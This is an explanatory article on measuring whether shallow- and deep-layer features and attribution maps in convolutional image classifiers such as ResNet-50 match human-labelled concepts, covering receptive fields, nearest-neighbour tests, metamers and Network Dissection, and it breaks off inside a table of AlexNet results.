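# Whether shallow-layer and deep-layer attributions in convolutional networks match semantic concepts, and how to measure the match

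## Feature vectors, layers and attribution maps

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for images. It turns a picture into a stack of number grids, turns that stack into another, and after dozens of such steps produces a score for each class, such as "labrador retriever" or "school bus". Training adjusts the weights in every step until the scores fit a large set of labelled pictures. Nobody specifies what the intermediate steps should respond to, so people who want to explain a decision look inside the network for concepts, meaning properties they can name and mark in an image, such as a colour, a texture, a wheel or other part, or a whole object. Mistakes are easy to make because several different things in a layer could match a concept, and each needs its own test.

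### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The network's basic operation, convolution, slides a kernel (a small block of weights, often 3×3) over the input. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the kernel by the matching weights and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so the kernel responds in much the same way to a pattern in the top left corner as to one at the bottom right. Each kernel covers all the input grids and produces one new grid, called a channel, so a layer with 64 kernels outputs 64 channels. A nonlinear step usually follows, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

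The grids also get smaller in deeper layers. A kernel can move two positions at a time (a stride of 2), which halves the width and height of its output. Pooling summarises small windows without any weights. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each window, and average pooling takes the mean.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network on which researchers still test many explanation methods. It takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. The first convolution has 64 kernels of 7 by 7 and a stride of 2, and produces 64 channels of 112 by 112. Max pooling then reduces each channel to 56 by 56. Four stages follow, with three, four, six and three blocks. Each block runs three convolutions (1 by 1, 3 by 3, 1 by 1) and adds its input to the result. This shortcut connection lets information bypass the block unchanged.

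| Stage | Grid | Channels | Positions | Spacing in the image | Theoretical receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 3,136 | 4 pixels | 35 pixels |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 784 | 8 pixels | 91 pixels |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 196 | 16 pixels | 267 pixels |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 49 | 32 pixels | 427 pixels |

As a rule of thumb, He et al. doubled the number of kernels whenever they halved the grid's height and width, which keeps the computing time per layer about the same. From each stage to the next, the number of positions therefore falls by a factor of four while the number of channels only doubles. Stage 1 outputs about 803,000 numbers and stage 4 about 100,000. Later stages have less spatial detail but describe each position with more numbers.

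After stage 4, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers without information about position. The last layer computes a score, or logit, for each of the 1,000 classes as a weighted sum of these numbers, and a softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. "Shallow" and "deep" describe a layer's place in this sequence. Stage 1 is shallow and has a fine grid, while stage 4 is deep and has a coarse one.

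### Units and feature vectors

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of activations, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. A slice along one channel is an activation map, which records how strongly a single detector, called a unit, responded at each position. A slice at one position is a feature vector, which lists the activations of all channels there. Stage 4 of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units and produces 49 feature vectors per image, each containing 2,048 numbers.

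*Respect the model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) gives two reasons to study the whole feature vector, even though single units are much easier to inspect. First, all the numbers in the vector depend on the same patch of the input, so together they form the layer's full description of that patch. Second, the inactive units matter too. Han and colleagues recorded which units were on and which were off while a network classified an image, then fed in a blank image and imposed the recorded on/off pattern. ResNet-50 still classified 56.9% of the validation images correctly in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, compared with 74.4% when given the real images. Much of the information the network needs is in the pattern across units, and inspecting only the strongest units misses it.

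### How much of the image a feature depends on

The theoretical receptive field of a feature vector is the region of the input that could affect it at all. Two 3 by 3 convolutions in a row give a field of 5 by 5 pixels, three give 7 by 7, and strides make it grow faster. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a general formula for its width:

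$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the kernel width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. The last column of the table applies this formula to the ResNet-50 in the torchvision library. Araujo and colleagues get 483 pixels at stage 4 for another implementation, which places its strides differently. In both implementations, the final receptive field is wider than the image.

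That number overstates what happens in practice. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by a derivative: how much does the output at the centre of a layer change when the pixel changes slightly? They define the effective receptive field as the pixels whose influence is not negligible. Central pixels win because they have more routes to the output. In one dimension, with kernels of width 2 and all weights equal to one, the number of routes from a pixel to the output after $n$ layers is a binomial coefficient, and binomial coefficients approach a bell curve as $n$ grows. For equal weights and kernels of width $k$ the standard deviation of that curve is

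$$\sigma = \sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$$

Twenty layers of width 3 have a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the influence of those pixels is distributed with a standard deviation of under 4 pixels, so nearly all of it comes from the middle 15 or so. The theoretical field grows in proportion to depth, while the effective field grows only with the square root of depth. Training widens the effective field somewhat. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, it grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150 during training, within a theoretical field of 505.

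Later measurements on full-size networks suggest that the effective receptive field grows even more slowly than the square root of depth. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) fitted a bell curve to the effective field at the last stage of torchvision's ResNets. The standard deviation was about 65 by 62 pixels for ResNet-50. It was slightly smaller, about 61 by 59, for ResNet-152, which has three times the layers and a theoretical field of 1,451 pixels. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) similarly reports that over 99% of the measured contributions in ResNet-101 came from 23.4% of the input area, and that extra layers barely enlarged that area.

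These widths limit how precisely a heatmap can locate the relevant pixels. Positions at stage 4 are 32 pixels apart, but one standard deviation to either side spans about 125 pixels, or roughly four positions. Neighbouring feature vectors therefore draw on heavily overlapping pixels, and a bright cell in a 7 by 7 map is only weak evidence that the relevant pixels lie in the square beneath it. The widths are also averages over many images. To find which pixels produced a particular feature in a particular image, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, compute a separate map for each case, called the instance-specific effective receptive field.

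### From a class score back to the image

An attribution map gives each position a score for its contribution to a chosen output, usually one class score. Most methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the class score would rise if an activation rose slightly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simple version that multiplies each activation by its gradient. A channel with activation 3 and gradient 0.5 at some position contributes 1.5 there. Summing these products over channels gives the map, with one score per position. Summing them over positions instead gives one score per channel, with no information about location.

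Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on class activation mapping, one of the most widely used families of methods, to which Grad-CAM belongs. The common form is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

where $A^k$ is the activation map of unit $k$ and $\alpha_k^c$ a weight for its importance to class $c$. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Whatever the choice, the map starts out on the grid of its layer: 49 values at stage 4, which software then stretches over 50,176 pixels, or 3,136 values at stage 1.

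A gradient measures local sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. A unit can matter a great deal to a decision even if increasing it slightly would change nothing. The 2018 article acknowledged that attribution had no clearly right answer, and Eshghi and colleagues still list uncertain faithfulness as a recurring gap in gradient-based methods.

### What can match a concept

The claim "this layer has learned bird heads" could be about a neighbourhood of feature vectors, a unit or direction, or an attribution map.

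All feature vectors of a layer lie in the same space, so one can measure the distance between them. One possible claim is that nearby vectors come from patches showing the same concept. In an example from Han and colleagues, the nearest neighbours of a deep-layer vector from the head of a fluffy bird are vectors from bird heads in other images. They report this as an empirical observation in an appendix on future work, and one example cannot establish how often neighbours come from patches showing different concepts. Testing the claim would require many vectors, chosen without regard to how well they illustrate it, and a baseline for how often unrelated vectors match in concept by chance.

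To test whether a unit matches a concept, we can use images in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. The unit matches "bird head" if, across many images, it responds strongly inside the areas marked as bird heads and weakly elsewhere. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, scores units this way. The same test works for a direction, which is a weighted combination of channels treated as a single unit.

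An attribution map also involves the class score, so it requires evidence about what the decision depended on. The obvious way to get this evidence is to change part of the image or layer and see whether the score changes.

A match in one of these does not imply a match in the others. Suppose a layer has only two units. Bird heads activate both, bicycle wheels activate only the left one, and leaves activate only the right one. Neither unit responds only to bird heads, yet the vectors for bird heads are separate from the rest, and the sum of the two units distinguishes them. Kim, Han and Kwak say they work with vectors because of this kind of mixing: single units often respond to unrelated concepts, because a network represents more features than it has channels. A unit can also respond to exactly one concept without the vectors grouping by that concept, since one unit among 2,048 hardly changes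 the distance between two vectors.

People most easily go wrong when they infer from a unit or direction that a concept affects the decision, because a layer can carry information about a concept that the rest of the network doesn't use. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reviews evidence that accurately recovering a concept from a layer doesn't establish its importance. Simple classifiers can recover concepts that are irrelevant to the task, and deleting a property from the representation often leaves the predictions unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. The network studies behind both papers' argument are mostly of language models, so they don't show how common the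 problem is in image classifiers, but the possibility is enough to require a separate test of whether a concept affects the decision. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) includes such a test by using two directions per concept, one to locate it in the image and another to measure how the prediction responds when the concept becomes stronger or weaker.

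A sensible-looking map also does not establish that any unit matches a concept. A map for "labrador" may cover the dog's head, but because the map sums over every channel, the same bright patch would appear whether the network relied on the ears, the fur's texture or the collar.

### Agreement with people and faithfulness

So far "match" has meant agreement with human labels. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network used, whether or not people find it sensible. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the two differ. A network is trained to detect tumours in X-rays, and every training image with a tumour also has a small cross printed at the bottom. The cross alone is enough to classify the training images correctly, so the network learns to rely on it.

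A correct attribution map of that network highlights the cross. A radiologist who has outlined the tumour will give this map no credit because it doesn't overlap the outlined area, and will prefer an incorrect map that covers the tumour. Editing the image would show which map is correct, since erasing the cross should make the tumour score collapse, while erasing only the tumour should barely change it.

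Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls such a cue spurious, meaning that it correlates with the label in the data without causing it, like a highway behind a car. A network that relies on a spurious cue can score well on test images from the same source and fail on images from elsewhere. So when a map disagrees with a human outline, either the map or the network may be at fault, and the overlap score alone isn't enough to tell which. The cross is also a concept, and the same map would score perfectly against an outline of it. A semantic alignment score therefore means little unless one knows which concept and measure were used.

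### The expectation about depth

Most of this literature assumes that convolutional networks detect edges in early layers and objects in later ones. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a progression from edges to shapes and object parts, and Domeniconi and colleagues give much the same account to explain why most methods take their maps from the last convolutional layer. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the article's 2018 demonstrations used GoogLeNet, an image classifier chosen because its units seemed unusually meaningful. Other networks may show the progression less clearly.

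*Size Matters* (2021) treats a layer's receptive field as an upper bound on the size of the features it can recognise. At stage 1 of ResNet-50, that bound is 35 pixels, less than a sixth of the image's width, so no unit there can respond to the whole of a dog that fills the frame. The bound doesn't rule out semantic concepts, though, because a unit could still respond to a whole dog in the distance or to a small printed cross.

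The other half, that deep layers respond to objects, does not follow from the architecture. A wide receptive field allows a unit to respond to a whole object but doesn't require it to. Shortcut connections can carry simple features past many blocks, and Luo and colleagues infer from the narrow effective receptive fields they found that a lot of local information survives many layers of convolution. A stage-4 unit could therefore respond to striped texture. Even if deep units do match objects, the tumour detector could have a stage-4 unit that responds cleanly to lungs, and its output could still depend on the cross.

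## Testing whether similar feature vectors have similar meaning

If nearby feature vectors have similar meanings, the nearest neighbors of a vector from a bird's head should mostly come from other birds' heads. Checking this requires only a pool of vectors and people to label image patches, but the result depends heavily on which vectors are in the pool.

### Retrieving neighbours and counting matches

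The first step is to run a few thousand images through the network, store feature vectors from one layer with the image and position each came from, and pick some vectors at random as queries. The next step is to retrieve the ten closest vectors from other images for each query. The query's own image is excluded because adjacent positions in a deep layer depend on mostly the same pixels, so their vectors would fill the list with near-copies.

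The closeness of two feature vectors can be measured by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, or by cosine similarity, which compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. The two can rank neighbours differently. For the vector (3, 4), cosine similarity ranks (6, 8) first, with a perfect score of 1, and (4, 3) second, at 0.96. Euclidean distance reverses the order, with (4, 3) at about 1.4 and (6, 8) at 5. Length reflects how strongly the layer responds overall, so a faint and a vivid version of the same pattern can be close by cosine similarity and far apart by Euclidean distance. *Coloring Deep CNN Layers with Activation Hue Loss* (2023), which classifies an image from the ten nearest matches of its feature vectors, first scales every vector to length one, which makes both measures rank neighbours identically. Without this scaling, it is worth running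 both measures, because a match that appears under only one may reflect response strength more than content.

Someone then has to name what each neighbour shows, looking only at the pixels in its effective receptive field. Kim and colleagues compute that field for each case with their own attribution method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition, so any error in that method carries over into the labels. People should label each patch separately and without seeing the query, because ten pictures side by side nearly always suggest a common theme.

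The last step compares the count with chance. If $m$ of $k$ neighbours show the concept and the concept makes up a fraction $p$ of the pool, then

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{m/k}{p}$$

Suppose 7 of the 10 neighbours of a bird-head vector are also bird heads. That is 35 times the rate expected by chance in a pool of mixed photographs where bird heads make up 2% of the vectors, but only 3.5 times in a pool of bird photographs where they make up 20%.

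Even from the bird pool, ten random draws would include seven or more heads less than once in a thousand tries, so luck doesn't explain either result. The two numbers differ because the mixed pool also contains photographs of other things. If each photograph contributes equally many vectors, bird photographs make up a tenth of that pool. A layer that grouped all vectors from bird photographs together, without separating heads from wings or branches, would still return 2 heads in 10, which is 10 times chance. So a factor of 10 in the 35 could come from telling birds from other things, and only the remaining 3.5 shows that the layer separates heads from the rest of a bird photograph. A claim that a layer groups bird heads therefore needs to be tested on the bird pool.

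A single query is weak evidence however many of its neighbours match, so it is more useful to average the count over many random queries. Even this average doesn't show whether all vectors with the same meaning are close together. Every neighbour of a bird-head vector can be a bird head while half of all bird heads are elsewhere in the space.

### From three neighbours to 50,000 vectors

The "fluffy bird head" example from Han and colleagues falls well short of this. In their figure, they break the vector down into vectors from an earlier layer, with labels such as "bird head", "beak" and "small animal head", but they base the label "fluffy bird head" on one query's three nearest neighbours, with no chance level for comparison. In a pool with 20% heads, three random draws will all be heads about once in 125 tries, so a person browsing a few hundred vectors could find such a picture even if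 the layer had no structure. The layer probably has some structure, but this figure can't show how much.

The 2026 sequel by Kim and colleagues works on a much larger scale. From each image they draw a single feature vector, with a probability proportional to its contribution to the output logits, which gives 50,000 vectors per layer. They then group the vectors by bisecting k-means, a method that splits the pool into two clusters, splits one of those again, and continues until it reaches a preset number. The mean of each cluster, its centroid, serves as a candidate concept. They set the number of clusters to eight times the number of channels, which in ResNet-50 leaves very few vectors per cluster in the deep stages:

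| Stage | Channels | Clusters | Average vectors per cluster | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 2,048 | 24 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 512 | 4,096 | 12 | 0.46–0.62 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 6 | 0.56–0.69 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 16,384 | 3 | 0.51–0.61 |

Kim and colleagues approximate each vector by a weighted sum of a few centroids. The last column shows the error, which is the length of the difference between the vector and its approximation, divided by the length of the vector. An error of 0.5 means the difference is half as long as the vector.

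These errors are not especially low, and even lower ones would not establish shared meaning, because the calculation uses no labels. With one cluster for every vector, the error could fall to almost zero whatever the vectors came from, and three vectors per cluster is not far from that. In the last stage-4 block tested, a typical vector is also approximated by a mix of about 105 of the 16,384 centroids, so even a centroid with an obvious meaning would account for only part of the vector. The paper used the error to choose among methods for building a graph of how concepts in one layer influence those in the next, and it was a sensible measure for that purpose. Clustering had lower error than the alternatives in most layers.

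They illustrate shared meaning with one class, grasshopper, in which the neighbours of three highly ranked centroids show antennae, eyes and bodies. They call this a qualitative sanity check, which seems right.

The sampling rule also affects what such clusters can show. Kim and colleagues chose it so that sky and grass would not dominate the pool, which is reasonable for tracing decisions. But it raises the share of object parts, much as the all-bird pool raised the share of heads, so any chance level has to come from the same weighted pool. It also removes many of the vectors most likely to count against the hypothesis, such as a patch of dry grass that lands among the feathers. And because the rule favours vectors that push class scores up, some of the agreement within a class results from the selection itself. The size of this bias in their data is unknown. *Experimental Observations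 of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022) gives a rough idea from a different setting, where groups of similar feature vectors were slightly more uniform in class when the sample favoured the foreground than when it was random.

### Clusters, classes and sub-concepts

The same work has a clearer result about depth. It labels each feature vector with the class of its source image, links similar vectors into a graph, and measures how uniform in class each node is. Nodes become more uniform in deeper layers. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) finds the same trend in VGG-16, an older network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on ten classes. The classes are thoroughly mixed in the earlier layers and almost completely separate by the thirteenth.

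This test gives decent evidence about classes but weak evidence about parts. It counts a patch of sky in a deer photograph as "deer", so a layer can score well by encoding the class at every position without distinguishing antler from sky. We would also expect high purity near the output of any accurate classifier. In ResNet-50, for instance, the average and weighted sum after stage 4 can't separate classes whose vectors are thoroughly mixed.

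Results are less clear when the tests use labelled concepts instead of classes. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, computed a vector for each concept in each image, chosen to separate the pixels marked as that concept from the background. They did this for six networks, some convolutional and some not, and examined how each concept's vectors were distributed. Some concepts split, as when nearby and distant cars form separate groups that only together make up what people call "car". Others overlap, as car, bus and truck do in one layer of an object detector. Splitting would barely affect a neighbour test, since the neighbours of a distant car are still cars, but overlap would directly lower the number of neighbours that share the concept.

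In *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, Gu and Tresp (2020) clustered the images of each concept by cosine distance at the first fully connected layer of VGG16, which comes after all the convolutions and describes the whole image with a single vector. Most images of a concept fell into one cluster, so they concluded that a single direction per concept was enough. This may not conflict with the earlier result, because a layer that summarises the whole image is less likely to separate near and far cars than one that describes individual positions. Gu and Tresp also built their concept vectors using only whether each unit was on or off. They found that some concepts spread much more widely than others, with images of the class "scale" varying a lot and images of indigo birds very little.

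Some evidence also suggests that distance between activations is not the best guide to visual similarity. *PURE* (2024) takes the 100 image patches that most strongly activate a unit and clusters them in two ways, by the layer's activations and by which units in earlier layers contributed to the response. It scores the clusters using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, instead of human labellers. Clusters based on the earlier contributions were better separated under CLIP in every experiment. This suggests that two patches can have similar activations in a layer even though they look different and the network processed them differently. CLIP's measure of similarity may differ from human judgment, so having people check a sample of the clusters would make the result more convincing.

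### Comparing distances with captions

Nearest neighbours use only the shortest distances in a layer. Representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, uses all of them. Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024), in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, applied it to 1,150 photographs from COCO, a collection in which five people have written a caption for each image. They turned each caption into 512 numbers with a language model that places sentences of similar meaning close together, and averaged the five. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$ they then computed a distance between the captions and another between the layer's activations, both as

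$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

The 1,150 images form about 660,000 pairs. A layer's score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances, which depends only on their rank order. The score is high if pairs of images with similar captions also tend to have similar activations.

In ResNets this score rises roughly linearly with depth, so the features become semantic gradually rather than only in the last layers. Training on captions, as in CLIP, raises the score further, mostly in later layers. In some vision transformers, which are not convolutional, the score peaks before the final layers and then declines.

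In the paper's largest comparison, Opiełka and colleagues took 1,505 layers from both kinds of network and measured how well the distances between images in each layer agreed with those in the visual cortex of people looking at COCO photographs. Layers with higher semantic scores also matched the brain scans better, with a correlation of 0.83. This makes it less likely that the caption-based score is an artifact of the language model, but the analysis doesn't test single feature vectors because it compares entire images. Two kitchen photographs, for example, can have similar captions and similar activations even if no individual vector stands for "kettle".

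### Texture, colour and background

Patches that share a concept usually share simpler properties too. Bird heads tend to be fluffy, contain a small dark circle and appear against blurred leaves or sky. A layer that responded only to fluffy texture would still score high on the bird-head test.

To show whether feature vectors are similar because of texture or concept, the pool should include patches with the same texture but a different concept, such as kitten fur, and patches with the same concept but a different texture, such as the bald heads of vultures. If kitten fur ranks closer to a fluffy bird head than a vulture's head does, the layer is mostly grouping by texture. To test the effect of background, the pool should also include heads against unusual backgrounds and the usual backgrounds without heads. Background is harder to rule out in deep layers, where the effective receptive field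 is wide enough to include much of what surrounds the head.

Even in fairly shallow layers, feature vectors may be similar because image patches share a texture rather than a meaning. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, searched for sets of images that were as different as possible while keeping a unit above 90% of its maximum activation. In an early-to-middle layer of VGG-19, some units responded to a pattern, such as a dark grid, regardless of its position or rotation. Others responded to a shape, such as a circle, only in a particular place, but tolerated changes in its colour and size. Units of the first kind make the layer's feature vectors more similar for any two patches of the same texture, whatever the texture belongs to. Units in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50 tolerated shifts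 in a pattern much less, so a result about texture in one architecture may not hold in another.

Colour seems to matter less in the deep layers of at least some networks. Gu and Tresp built vectors for 47 textures, 10 materials and 11 colours from labelled images, then retrieved the ImageNet photographs closest to each. This worked for textures and materials but not for colours. Turning all the photographs grey also reduced the accuracy of VGG16 and AlexNet only slightly, and retraining restored it. So when deep VGG16 vectors are close, shared texture is a likely reason and shared colour an unlikely one. Shallower layers differ, since Kim and colleagues trace the class "house finch" in ResNet-50 partly to a cluster for "red" in a lower layer.

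Limited evidence suggests that feature vectors can be close for reasons other than a similar background. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) took the images that activated one unit near the end of Inception V3, another image classifier, and clustered them by Euclidean distance. The images formed two clusters, one of general underwater scenes, such as coral, and one of scuba divers. Both presumably contain a lot of blue water, so water alone can't explain the split. This was only one unit, chosen as an example.

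Opiełka and colleagues tested the effect of simple visual properties by pasting a small picture near the edge of each photograph, covering a tenth of its area, and measuring how much the layer's agreement with the original captions changed. Some of the pasted pictures differed in meaning from the photograph, some stood out through colour, brightness or orientation, and some did both. In ResNets trained on ImageNet, a conspicuous picture disturbed the agreement even when its meaning fitted the photograph. When its meaning did not fit, conspicuousness added to the disturbance. With CLIP training this extra effect disappeared. So in an ordinary ResNet, visual contrast partly determines how close together two images are, even on a score designed to capture meaning.

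### Metamers

In all these tests, the queries and the pool come from photographs or lightly edited photographs. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead started from white noise and adjusted its pixels until the activations at a chosen stage of the network nearly matched those of a photograph. The result is a metamer, an image that differs from the photograph in its pixels but produces nearly the same activations at that stage and every later one.

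A metamer qualified only if the network assigned it the same class as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far better, on three measures, than the activations of random image pairs matched each other. Because the match covers the whole stage, the metamer's feature vector at each position lies very close to the photograph's. If closeness guaranteed shared meaning, a metamer of a bird should look like a bird.

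People then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from shallow stages were usually recognisable. Recognition fell with depth in all ten standard vision networks and was near chance (about 6%) at the deepest stages, where many metamers look like noise. Participants' mistakes had no detectable pattern, so the images did not consistently resemble some other category. Poor optimisation does not explain this well, because the activations matched closely and the remaining differences did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Networks trained without labels also produced unrecognisable metamers.

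The claim that a certain vector encodes "bird head" usually means that the vector occurs only when the patch contains a bird head. The metamer experiment refutes that claim for standard networks. Metamers show less about ordinary use, because nobody will ever photograph such an image.

### Robust training, ensembles and other invariances

Feather and colleagues tried several changes to the network that make metamers more recognisable. Adversarial training helped most, according to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). It trains the network on images with small perturbations designed to fool it, which makes the network robust to them. Even so, late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than photographs in every model the team tested.

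They also found that people could recognise a network's metamers roughly to the extent that other networks could. That suggests the noise-like images depend on peculiarities of a single network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) followed up this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by matching several networks at once. Their optimisation switches networks every few steps to keep the image from matching only one of them. With a mixed set of four convolutional networks, or a set of robust ones, metamers from a layer at 80% of the depth became recognisable, while those from late layers of a single network were still unrecognisable. Average accuracy for late-layer metamers was about 42%, compared with less than 20% in most previous experiments.

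The accuracy figures in this study come from other networks rather than people, and the study used a layer at 80% of the depth rather than the last one. Within those limits, the result narrows the problem by showing that what several convolutional networks have in common constrains an image much more tightly than any one of them does. The problem remains for a single layer, because someone explaining a particular network's decision has only that network's vectors.

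Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, found that networks in the same architectural family tend to share such peculiarities. They attached 80 pretrained networks from 15 families to models that predict responses in human visual cortex, and generated 9,000 images that each preserved the predictions of one whole family. On a scale where 0 means an identical prediction and 1 means a difference as large as that between two unrelated photographs, the error was about 0.09 within the generating family and 0.41 in other families. Some of this gap is expected, since the images were optimised for the generating family. But the differences among the other families were also highly repeatable, so which images produce equivalent predictions depends systematically on the architecture. The study concerns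 predicted brain responses and did not test whether people recognise the images.

Feature vectors can also be far apart and share a meaning. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) changed an image to move it as far as possible from the original in the space of a chosen layer, while keeping the activation of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", close to its original value. They used an image generator trained on natural pictures to keep the search away from pure noise. Moving the image in pixel space mostly changed brightness and contrast. In a middle layer, it mostly changed texture and colour, and in a deep layer, viewpoint or the number of objects. Two views of a cup can therefore be far apart in a deep layer of ResNet-50 and still produce similar activation in the "cup" output unit.

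Twenty-five people then tried to sort the images into 12 categories. Images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were easier to recognise than those from the standard one at every depth. The advantage shrank in the deep layer because recognition fell with depth for the robust network and rose for the standard one. This rise can't be compared directly with the metamer result, which appears to be the opposite, because the two methods hold different things fixed. A metamer starts from noise and preserves an entire layer. Tausani and colleagues start from a generator of natural-looking images, preserve a single output, and search for the most distant image that still produces it. In their results, robust training makes a network's equivalences more sensible to people at the pixel level but helps much less in deep layers, which is a reason not to treat it as a general cure.

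### Natural images and all possible inputs

In deeper layers, photographs of the same class move closer together and metamers become harder to recognise. Both trends plausibly have the same cause. Once a layer gives two inputs the same activations, later layers cannot distinguish them, so differences the network discards cannot be recovered. Discarding differences in lighting and pose brings photographs of one class together, but it also removes constraints that would have kept noise images away from them. Training uses photographs and has little direct effect on which activations noise images produce.

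The evidence therefore supports only a statistical claim: in natural images like those in the pool, two vectors that are close in a deep layer are more likely than chance to come from the same kind of thing. Measurements support this for classes and whole scenes. For parts such as bird heads, the claim rests mostly on illustrated examples, and counting matches against the right pool, with texture and background controlled, could still weaken it considerably.

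The stronger claim, that any input producing such a vector shows the concept, is false for the standard networks tested. This matters most when an input is synthetic, manipulated or unlike the photographs in the pool. For such an input, finding that the ten photographs with the closest feature vectors all show bird heads is little evidence that the input contains a bird.

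## Scoring single units against labelled concepts at each depth

Neighbour tests use the whole feature vector. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turned the comparison with human-marked areas into a score for single units. The score works in any convolutional layer and needs no extra training.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

The method needs images labelled with many kinds of concept. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), which covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. A program assigned one of the colours to every pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

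The procedure for a unit $k$ is:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the new pixels by interpolation. The pixels at or above $T_k$ form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
4. For every concept $c$, compare the unit's mask with the concept mask $L_c(x)$, using the intersection over union (IoU):

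$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Give the unit the label of its highest-scoring concept, and call it a detector of that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

The vertical bars denote pixel counts. The sums run over all images with at least one label in the same category as $c$, such as "object". To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count its unique detectors, meaning the different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten units that all detect dogs count once.

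Suppose the dataset had only three images. In the first, the unit's mask covers 30 pixels and a dog covers 60, with 20 pixels in both, so the union is 70. In the second, a dog covers 40 pixels and the mask covers none. The third has no dog, but the mask covers 10 pixels. The total intersection is 20 pixels and the total union is 70 + 40 + 10 = 120, which gives an IoU of about 0.17. Both the missed dog and the false positive lower the score.

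This unit passes easily because 0.04 is a lenient cut-off. If the unit's mask and the concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, the unit passes once about 8% of its mask lies on the concept, compared with 0.5% by chance. So a "dog detector" in this literature is a unit whose strongest responses fall on dogs much more often than chance, but it can still miss dogs and respond to other things. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

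### What kinds of concept appear at each layer

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the same work, breaks the results down by layer for AlexNet. This early network has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and was trained here to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. To find out which units people could make sense of, three raters wrote short phrases for each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other raters judged whether the phrase was valid. The table counts the units whose phrase passed, sorted by type of concept, and shows how often raters accepted two kinds of label for these units in a further test.

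| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units people could describe | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human phrases accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
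| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

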